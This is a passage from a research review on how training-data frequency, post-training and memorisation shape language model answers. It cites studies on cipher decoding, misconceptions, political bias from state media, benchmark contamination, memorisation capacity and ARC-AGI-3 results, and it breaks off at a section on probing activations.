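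Newer chatbots still do better on popular subjects, though the gap varies. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the reference facts about obscure entities and 39% of those about popular ones, while Llama 4 Scout recalled less than 9% in every group. The effect of repetition also builds unevenly during training. *LMEnt* (2025) compared saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter model from different points in its training. Between one copy and the next, the model both learned and forgot more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones.

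None of these studies compared how many pages gave the right answer with how many gave a wrong one. They show that models need repeated exposure to a fact to learn it, but not that models give the most common answer when pages disagree.

### Common tasks and likely sentences

How often something appears in training text also affects a model's skills. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, it averaged 36% accuracy. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the least common tenth, although even the least common numbers appeared millions of times in its training text. For addition, where the model averaged 88%, the gap was 17 points.

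The correlation between how common a number is and how accurately the model multiplies by it may partly reflect difficulty, since common numbers such as 10 and 20 are also easier to multiply by. But GPT-J's accuracy was over 20 points higher on 24 than on 23, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. The result is good evidence against a general multiplication procedure in this model, but weak evidence for the majority argument, because a wrong product of 23 and 18 is not a widely held belief.

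In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had both been post-trained. They compared common tasks with rare ones that take about the same work. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Many web pages illustrate a shift of three, because Julius Caesar used it, but few illustrate a shift of two.

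| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of three | 76% | Decode a shift of two | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

(The common formula in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.) As a check, McCoy and colleagues also asked for lists of numbers in ascending and descending order, which web text mentions about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order.

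A second set of tests kept the task fixed and varied how likely the correct answer was as a piece of English. When GPT-4 had to decode text whose letters had been shifted by 13 places, it was right 51% of the time if the answer was a sentence from a news site, but only 13% of the time if some of the words had been replaced with unlikely ones and the order shuffled. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in counting. GPT-4 counted a list of letters correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

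GPT-4's mistakes show commonness acting as a vote. When a coded message read "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the sentence is in general. For someone who has mastered the cipher, only one sentence fits, so its general likelihood doesn't matter. But suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, and its reading of the code favours "owl" over "own" by only 20 to 1. If "own" is 1,000 times as likely in that sentence, the model will favour "own" by 50 to 1. If its reading favoured "owl" by a million to one, it would get the word right. On shifts GPT-4 had barely learned, its output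 sometimes had nothing to do with the message. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be".

So a model tends to give common answers when it is uncertain what the evidence in the prompt implies. The majority argument describes such cases well, but a more skilled model might not behave the same way. McCoy and colleagues varied the questions but not the training text, so the link to web frequency remains a correlation. They also say their claim is about which tasks are harder for models, not which are impossible.

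In their follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. It joined the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. When the researchers made the tests harder, for instance by asking for lists in which every word began with "i", it again did better on common tasks than on rare ones. It also used more reasoning tokens on some rare tasks, even when it got them right.

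Reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation for the improvement, but o1-preview may have differed from GPT-4 in other ways. Prompts that spelled out a method for the task also helped in *Strategy-Induct* (2026), especially on the uncommon shifts. Frequency still matters in other tasks. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found that models restored 30.2% of common scrambled Chinese, Japanese and Korean expressions and 9.9% of rare ones, though the type of scrambling mattered too. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses ciphers in which the message gives no reason to favour any particular shift, so the model's choice reflects its default preference.

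### Misconceptions and model size

The majority argument most clearly predicts errors on questions that many people get wrong. *TruthfulQA* (2021), the test of common misconceptions that Joshi and colleagues later used, calls these errors "imitative falsehoods" because a model makes them by imitating its training text. When the test came out, larger models repeated more of these falsehoods than smaller ones. *TruthfulQA* suggested that scaling models up was unlikely to solve the problem.

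The prediction loss gives a reason to expect larger models to repeat common errors more often. A very small model may not associate any particular city with the words "The capital of Australia is". A larger one will have learned how often people wrongly write "Sydney" next, and it lowers its loss by giving "Sydney" a matching probability. But the test uses questions written to draw out false answers, so it can't show whether larger models are less accurate in general. The comparison between sizes is also a correlation, since nobody changed the training text.

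Later training can change a model's TruthfulQA score a great deal, as Joshi and colleagues found when they trained a model on true answers to some of the questions. Researchers now also use TruthfulQA to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training. A chatbot's high score today is therefore poor evidence that *pre-training* no longer teaches misconceptions.

### Political opinions

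Unlike questions about misconceptions, opinion questions have no answer key, but researchers can compare a model's answers with those of real people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) did this with 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. One OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden. Real respondents were much less unanimous, as is the web, so frequency matching can't explain the figure.

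Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, note that Santurkar and colleagues found base models further to the right and fine-tuned ones further to the left. To find out why, they tested three publicly available reward models trained on people's preferences between answers. These gave higher scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones on the same topics. Fulay and colleagues then trained their own reward models from base models, using only true and false statements, with explicitly political content removed. In 11 of 12 cases these also favoured left-leaning statements, although on taxes they favoured the right. This intervention on post-training shifted political opinions using data that hardly mentioned politics. The researchers couldn't explain the effect, but they suggest that the models may have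 learned in pre-training which factual issues are politically charged.

Other evidence suggests that models' political leanings come from the pre-training text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the policy stances in training documents with those of models trained on them, and found an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, a family of models with public training data, the correlation was 0.91 for the base model and 0.93 to 0.96 after later stages of training. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's leanings on Supreme Court cases and those of its post-training data, but fewer than half of the 32 cases came up in that data.

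A model's answers can correlate highly with its training text without matching the proportions in that text. If 55%, 60% and 65% of documents supported three policies, and 90%, 95% and 100% of the model's answers did, the correlation would be perfect. The order of support would be the same, but the model's answers would show far less disagreement.

### One author, many pages

Governments can change which view is most common in web text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied articles that the Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts for newspapers to print, and articles from an official news app. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, 3.1 million documents (1.64% of the total) shared long passages with this material, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that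 mentioned certain leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. This makes it harder for a model to treat them as a single source and discount them, as it should with copies. Without that discount, a simple tally would count a few official authors many thousands of times.

Waight and colleagues continued the pre-training of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on three separate sets of Chinese text: scripted articles, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other web pages. They gave each resulting model the same standard post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets had weaker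 effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 randomly sampled web pages both answered yes, while the one trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

Because this is an intervention, it shows that such text can shift a model's opinions, but not how much it shifts those of a commercial model, whose training data mixes it with trillions of other tokens. For commercial models, Waight and colleagues compared answers across languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then had nine research assistants compare the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China.

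The gap was wider in larger models, rising from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o when another language model was the judge. Across 37 countries, the less free the press was, the more pro-government the models' answers were in the local language relative to English. Waight and colleagues replicated these results on the newest models available when the paper came out. These comparisons are correlational, and all the commercial models had been through post-training. People who write in Chinese may also be more favourable to China than those who write in English, whether or not they follow a script. Waight and colleagues accept that each study's results have other possible explanations, and base their conclusion on all six studies together.

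The language of a question, like the cues in the source-mixture formula, makes some writers more likely than others. A model can therefore have different "most common" views on the same question in different languages. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models' answers about the war in Ukraine changed with the language in ways that resembled public opinion, United Nations votes and aid to Ukraine. The study didn't trace the answers to particular training text. Answers in small languages may be especially easy to influence. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

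### How post-training narrows answers

Even if one coffee joke dominates the web, a model that matched the text would sometimes tell others. A chatbot that always tells the same one therefore doesn't prove that pre-training limits models to the most common answers. Much of the uniformity may come from post-training.

One cause is typicality bias, a preference for the familiar among the people who rate answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would also learn the bias.

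A short calculation shows what this does. In a standard form of post-training, the model gains reward for good answers and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. If $p_0(y)$ is the base model's probability for an answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Now suppose the reward is the answer's real quality, $q(y)$, plus a bonus for familiarity, $\alpha\log p_0(y)$. Then

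$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, post-training keeps the base model's ranking but shifts probability toward the more common answers, which is the same as sampling from the base model at a lower temperature. If the base model tells one coffee joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time, the first joke's share rises to 69% when $\alpha=\beta$ and to 88% when $\alpha=4\beta$.

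The effect can be too strong for a user to reverse by raising the temperature. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that had to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of attempts. In some cases one option was over a million times as likely as another (a gap of more than 14 nats), and at a temperature of 2 it would still be about 1,100 times as likely. The same models could describe the correct distribution when asked, and the paper attributes the failure to post-training.

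Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, uses this ability to describe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then drawing one at random according to those probabilities. If this produces jokes that the model would otherwise almost never produce, post-training can't have erased them.

Post-training doesn't always make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on example answers can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. It reports stronger evidence that training on people's preferences reduces variety.

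Different companies' models may also resemble each other. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined three of its main results. The 2025 paper's best-known example was that responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters, but several methods of analysis contradicted this. The 2025 paper also compared responses to one prompt with responses to unrelated prompts. That test was too easy, because any two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe.

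Schaeffer and colleagues still found some unexplained similarity and leave open whether the hivemind is real, but they found that prompts could reliably make the responses more varied. Any remaining similarity could come from pre-training, post-training or both. Kandpal and colleagues found that the same trivia facts tended to be common or rare across five separately collected text datasets, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Companies that train on similar text may get similar models even if they share nothing else.

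### What context can bring out

Context often matters more than overall frequency. "May" usually expresses possibility but can also express permission, and "must" usually expresses obligation but can also mark an inference, as in "she must be home by now". *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) compared how models interpret these words with how common each meaning is in English. The next-word models trained on general text favoured the more common meaning only when the sentence lacked enough context to show which was meant. This is a correlation, and it relies on published word counts rather than the models' own training text, but it is what we would expect from a model that matched frequencies *given the context*.

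In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Wikipedia passages similarly led a chatbot to produce obscure facts that it couldn't give in answer to a plain question. This is good evidence that a model can give a minority or specialist answer when the context calls for it. But a user who doesn't know that a specialist answer exists may not know what context to supply.

And as with Cunningham's astrologers, the specialist view that context brings out may be the worse one.

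### Questions without an agreed answer

Questions such as whether a tax is fair or a war is justified may have no correct answer for a model to prefer over a popular one. There are still at least two ways a model could do better than repeating the most common view.

A model could represent the range of opinion accurately, but matching how often views appear in text isn't enough, because the share of documents that express a view isn't the share of people who hold it. Suppose 30% of people oppose a policy but write only 5% of the text about it. A model that matches the text will produce their view 5% of the time. But if the text includes opinion polls, a model that can use them could report the 30%. Santurkar and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing models' answers with surveys, and the model whose answers showed 99% approval of Biden did very badly. A model that can describe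 a distribution of opinion but not sample from it would be adequate for a reader who wants to know what people think, but much less useful to researchers who run a model many times as a substitute for survey respondents.

A model could also weigh reasons. An argument doesn't become stronger when a thousand websites copy it, so such a model would change its answer after training on a new argument or fact, but not after training on more copies of an old one. Researchers could test this by training one model on many copies of an argument, another on a single copy, and a third on a single copy plus a good objection. Waight and colleagues' experiment shows that scripted articles change a model's answers, but it doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of the articles' content.

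Many disputes involve both facts and values. For example, people disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment and about whether a given loss of jobs would be worth it. A model could follow the evidence on the factual question and set out the competing considerations on the question of values. Fulay and colleagues' results suggest that training may not separate the two. They trained reward models only on statements of fact, but the models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values.

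## Memorisation and interpolation as explanations

The link between frequency and accuracy shows which answers models tend to get right, but not how models produce them. Felin and Holweg attribute the answers to a superhuman capacity for memorising. Other critics say models interpolate, meaning they fill in new cases from nearby examples. Researchers use both words in several senses, and evidence against a claim in one sense often doesn't count against it in the others.

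### What a model might have stored

Suppose a model correctly says that twelve pens cost £8 if three cost £2. It may have stored a page with that exact question and answer, which is verbatim recall. It may have learned a general method from the many pages that work through such problems and filled in the new numbers, which is template reuse. Or it may have blended the answers to similar questions, as an estate agent values a house from recent sales on the same street. For a question like "What is the capital of Australia?", the model can also recall a stated fact and express it in words that no page used.

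These accounts lead to different predictions. A model that relies on verbatim recall should fail when someone changes the numbers in a problem. One that reuses templates should cope with new numbers but fail on a problem that needs an unfamiliar method. One that blends should get worse as the question becomes less like anything in its training text.

*SoK* (2023), a survey of the subject, defines memorisation roughly as learning that involves only a little generalisation, and accepts that there is no clear line between memorisation and generalisation. On this view, repeating a fact takes no generalisation, imitating a person's style takes some, and writing an original story takes a lot. Two people could therefore agree about everything a model does but disagree about whether to call it memorisation.

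François Chollet, who created the Keras software library and the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, is a prominent defender of the memorisation account. A blog post by Willison (2024) quotes him calling language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" that works "via memorization and interpolation". He thought this could be tremendously useful for known tasks that match the training data. In another post that year, reproduced in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he wrote that models could retrieve stored "program templates" but could not adapt to something new, at least until someone put them in a search loop or used similar methods. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

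Chollet thinks models do more than look up answers. But in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he complains that large-scale pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization". In March 2026, he told Fast Company Middle East, in *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, that models contain many abstractions and more knowledge than any person, but have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time". So he expects them to do well on familiar kinds of problem, even when the details are new, and to fail when a problem is really new.

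### The geometry of interpolation

Interpolation also has a precise geometric meaning. If each training example is a list of $d$ numbers, and so a point in $d$-dimensional space, a new point $x$ counts as interpolation when it is a weighted average of the training points:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i=1$$

The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the training data, and anything outside it is extrapolation. In two dimensions, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

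Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that by this definition trained models almost never interpolate. They cite a theorem that, for points drawn evenly from a ball, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull as $d$ grows unless the number of training points exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. That is roughly 50 points in 20 dimensions and 11 trillion in 100. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, and a high-dimensional space has a huge number of directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the same definition and gives a related intuition, that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary.

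Real images behave the same way, even after a trained network has converted them into a more organised form. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun took a network that represents each image with 512 numbers and kept only a few of them. With 10 numbers, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did.

Balestriero and colleagues conclude that interpolation in this sense is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. This is right, but it also means that their result can't refute Chollet. A photograph slightly brighter than every training photograph lies outside the hull, yet a program that copied the label of the most similar training image would probably classify it correctly. That program would extrapolate on nearly every new image while doing nothing except looking up neighbours. Being inside the hull doesn't make a problem easy,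 either. The number 7 lies between 6 and 8, but averaging the answers for 6 and 8 won't tell you whether 7 is even. (Some theorists also say that a model "interpolates" when it fits its training data with zero loss, which is a different matter.)

The more interesting claim is about how a model gets from old cases to a new one. A simple version says that its answer is a blend,

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{i} w(x,x_i)\,y_i$$

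where $y_i$ is the answer to training example $x_i$, and the weight $w$ is larger when $x_i$ resembles the new question $x$. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, describe a view of this kind called "approximate retrieval", on which some outputs are weighted combinations of similar training documents.

Whether this claim is testable depends on what "resembles" means. If two problems resemble each other when they share words, the claim makes clear predictions and is probably false for arithmetic. If they resemble each other when the same method solves both, the claim is much harder to refute. But a model would then need to recognise which method a problem requires to find similar ones, and that is a large part of the understanding the claim was supposed to make unnecessary.

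### How much a model can store

Verbatim recall is the easiest explanation to check, because a model can store only a limited amount. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?*. They count a text as memorised to the extent that the model makes it shorter to encode. To separate this from generalisation, they subtract the reduction that a reference model would give by capturing the general patterns of the data. For example, a model that can calculate $2^{100}$ may produce the answer without having memorised it, even if the calculation was in its training text.

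The researchers first trained small transformers on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns, so a model can only get better at predicting them by storing them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. As they added sequences, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

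If the same figure holds for much larger networks, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text, which would be about 2,000 times its capacity. Even if lossless compression could shrink the text to a tenth of its size, the model could store only about 1/200 of it.

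The researchers then repeated the experiment with web text, which does have patterns. Models memorised small training sets. Their predictions on new text got worse as the amount of training text approached their capacity, then improved rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which makes it generalise.

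They also gave models the beginnings of training passages and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the rest. With very small training sets and 32-token openings, it always reproduced the rest. As the training sets grew, the success rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for passages the model had never seen. At that point, a correct continuation was no evidence of memorisation, because the model continued new text correctly about as often.

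However, Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates, and the web is full of them. A model has plenty of room for famous speeches, software licences and other passages that appear thousands of times, so verbatim recall can explain why models reproduce them, and perhaps why models answer a widely published exam correctly. It can't explain how they handle most ordinary text, but the capacity limit doesn't rule out a very large store of facts and methods. If storing a fact took 100 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model would have room for almost 300 million facts.

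### Which documents an answer depends on

The most direct way to test whether an answer depends on a document is to remove the document from the training text, retrain the model, and see whether the answer changes. Kandpal and colleagues did something similar for trivia, removing documents in bulk. Retraining separately for each of millions of documents is infeasible, so *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of removing each one with influence functions.

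An influence function estimates what would happen if a document counted slightly more in training. For a document $x$, the score is

$$\mathcal I(x)=-\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal L(x,\theta)$$

Here $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, and $\mathcal L$ is the prediction loss on the document. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal L$ determines the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the overall loss curves in each direction, so its inverse accounts for how much moving the parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ measures how much the answer's log-probability changes as the parameters move. A high score means that giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

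Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents, a sample of about 2.5 billion tokens, for two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, which covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, this happened only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Many of the answers to individual steps were in the sample, but the documents that contained them weren't especially influential. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others too, even though the numbers were different. Pages with a formula or code for finding a slope ranked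 in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

This is good evidence against the idea that the models retrieve answers to sums. It is much weaker evidence against Chollet's view, because it is roughly what we would expect if models reuse templates. One of the influential documents was a short JavaScript program that calculates the slope between any two points, which is a very clear example of a "program template". The study shows that models can learn a method from some documents and apply it to other numbers, but all the methods were standard ones that the documents explained.

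The sample may also have missed rare documents that the models relied on heavily. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this but think it unlikely, partly because the sample contained so many answers to the steps, and these had little influence. The scores depend on several approximations. However, removing high-scoring documents from a model's fine-tuning data in a separate test lowered its accuracy more than removing random ones. The researchers traced only the pre-training data, although the models that wrote the answers had also been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

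Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, found a similar difference between facts and reasoning by counting phrases. For each task, they listed pairs of related phrases, one from the question and one from the answer, and counted how often each pair appeared together in a training document. They compared these counts with the probabilities that Pythia, a family of base models with up to 12 billion parameters, gave to the answers. On trivia questions, the rank correlation exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. On translation and school mathematics, the correlation wasn't statistically significant. In translation, larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never appeared together in the training text.

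But Wang and colleagues define generalisation as disagreement with the counts, so a model that guessed at random would be classed as generalising perfectly. This matters for the mathematics result, because the Pythia models got less than 5% of the problems right. The translation result is more convincing, because the larger models could do the task.

### Predicting the predictor

If stored word sequences explain a model's output, counts of those sequences should predict it. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how far this works, using rules that look at up to the last seven tokens and either keep each token, ignore it or replace it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed those exact words in the training text, and another counts what followed "the", any word, and "dog". For each prediction by a transformer,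 Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's.

The best rule's most likely next token matched the model's 79% of the time for a model trained on simple children's stories, and 68% of the time for a larger model trained on Wikipedia. These figures support the stochastic parrot view less strongly than they seem to, because Nguyen chose among several hundred rules *after* seeing what the model predicted. A single rule fixed in advance, which used the longest matching sequence of up to seven tokens, agreed with the story model only 57% of the time. Nguyen calls the rules a description of the model, not an explanation, which would require saying beforehand which rule the model will follow.

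Many tokens are also easy to predict from a few words of context, such as the "of" in "a cup of". Agreement on those tokens is weak evidence of how the models predict tokens that need reasoning, like the culprit's name in Sutskever's detective novel. As training went on, the models' predictions moved away from the rules that used little context and kept getting closer to those that used more.

Transformers aren't especially good at storing this kind of statistic. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that they do worse than simple counting when the next symbol follows arbitrary probabilities. A system that was basically a table of word sequences should do well on this task.

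### Familiar problems with changed details

Another test of memorisation is to change a familiar problem and see whether the model can still solve it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave models standard tasks with unusual rules, such as adding numbers in base nine instead of base ten. The models did much worse than on the usual versions, though they still solved some problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, took school mathematics problems and changed the names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and fell much further when the researchers added a sentence irrelevant to the answer. *Too Big to Think* (2025) cites similar work by Nezhurina and colleagues, in which GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus failed badly on simple reasoning problems.

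These results show that the models of the time depended on familiar material, but they don't show that the models had only stored answers. A model with only stored answers would fail almost every altered problem, not just more of them than of the originals. Altered problems can also be harder for other reasons. Most people add more slowly and less accurately in base nine, and larger numbers make mistakes more likely. Someone who has learned to expect every number in a school problem to matter may well try to use an irrelevant one.

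Newer models have also overcome some of these failures. In McCoy and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-4 nearly always failed to join the second letters of words, an altered version of a common task, but o1-preview almost always succeeded. Even if reinforcement learning produced the improvement, a failure on an altered task can be temporary.

### Reworded test questions

High scores can mislead if the test questions and answers appear in the training text, because the model may have memorised the answers. Developers therefore search their data for test questions and delete the copies they find. But the usual filters look for matching strings of text, so they miss reworded questions.

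Spiesberger and colleagues call training on reworded test questions "soft contamination", and they looked for it in Olmo 3's public training data. They searched 1% of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data, and found equivalents of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and of 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. One test problem was to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data had a differently written function that did the same thing. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents they found. The post-training data also held exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, though the developers have since fixed this.

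The MBPP figure is less damning than it looks. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as an equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, so more general problems that use the same algorithm also count. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, so we should expect a large collection of code to include it. A student who had read a textbook that covered the exercise would also be "contaminated" in this sense. The important question is how far the benefit spreads, which the researchers tested by training models on reworded questions.

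They split MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short narratives, into two halves. They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of the questions in one half, along with worked reasoning by a stronger model. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 66% to 86–88%, and it rose just as much on the half the model hadn't trained on. Training on the corpus passages that were most similar to the questions, but not equivalent to them, made almost no difference. Training on the reworded questions also didn't improve the model's score on a separate detective-story test, which stayed near chance.

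Recall of particular answers can't explain the improvement on the untouched half. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalisation, meaning that the model improved on one test but not on related ones. This fits template reuse very well. The evidence that the benefit stays within one test is weaker, because a test the model can barely do is a poor way to detect a modest improvement. Training on reworded MBPP problems also raised the score on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, so the skill did spread in that case. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles hardly helped, and one way of altering them lowered accuracy.

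In a more realistic test, they mixed four reworded copies of each of 125 MuSR questions into 10,000 ordinary training examples, matching the rate they estimated for real training data. Three models each scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half of the test than when trained without the copies. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because training without the copies lowered its accuracy. All these experiments used fine-tuning, and the same material scattered through pre-training could have a different effect.

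Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the improvement in language models' test scores is partly shallow. They do not claim it is an illusion, and they warn against reading their work as a debunking of the models. A cleaner way to exclude contamination is to train only on text written before the answer existed.

### Games without instructions

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-3 to test what he thinks models can't do. It is a set of small video games, each different, played on a grid of coloured squares with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to press buttons, work out what they do, and guess what counts as winning. A perfect score means completing every level in no more moves than a human baseline. When the test came out in March 2026, Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models do badly because they rely on "memorization and retrieval" and have never seen the games before.

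The scores on its semi-private games changed quickly:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its own notes | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |

The first two figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the others from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%, also with a special setup.

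Some of the early failures had little to do with memorisation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could retain its earlier reasoning. It then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues had the same model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. This raised Sol's score on the public games from 13% to 95%, with a second attempt at the games where it did badly. The model's parameters hadn't changed, so it must already have had most of the knowledge it needed but lacked a way to build on its own discoveries.

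This is strong evidence against Chollet's claim that current models can't recombine what they know to make sense of something new. But in the March interview, he said that solving the games would count only if the model hadn't trained on millions of games, and that even a near-perfect score wouldn't be human-level intelligence, because the games are so simple. His 2024 exception for models in a search loop also covers Zeng and colleagues' method fairly well.

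But none of these scores came from a base model. Sol and Astra had been post-trained, and they solved the games by testing ideas over many moves. Template reuse is still a plausible explanation for much of what a base model does well when it has to answer at once. Abreu and colleagues' model, for example, was much worse at combining two facts when it couldn't write down the intermediate answer.

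## What the networks compute inside

A model that reuses templates and a model with a general method can give the same answers, so researchers also look inside the network. Before it outputs probabilities, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. If these numbers track something the text never states, such as the positions of the pieces in a game, the model is doing more than counting which words follow which.

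### Reading and editing activations

Researchers find out what the activations contain by training a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. If it predicts correctly on new examples, the activations contain the fact in an easily readable form.

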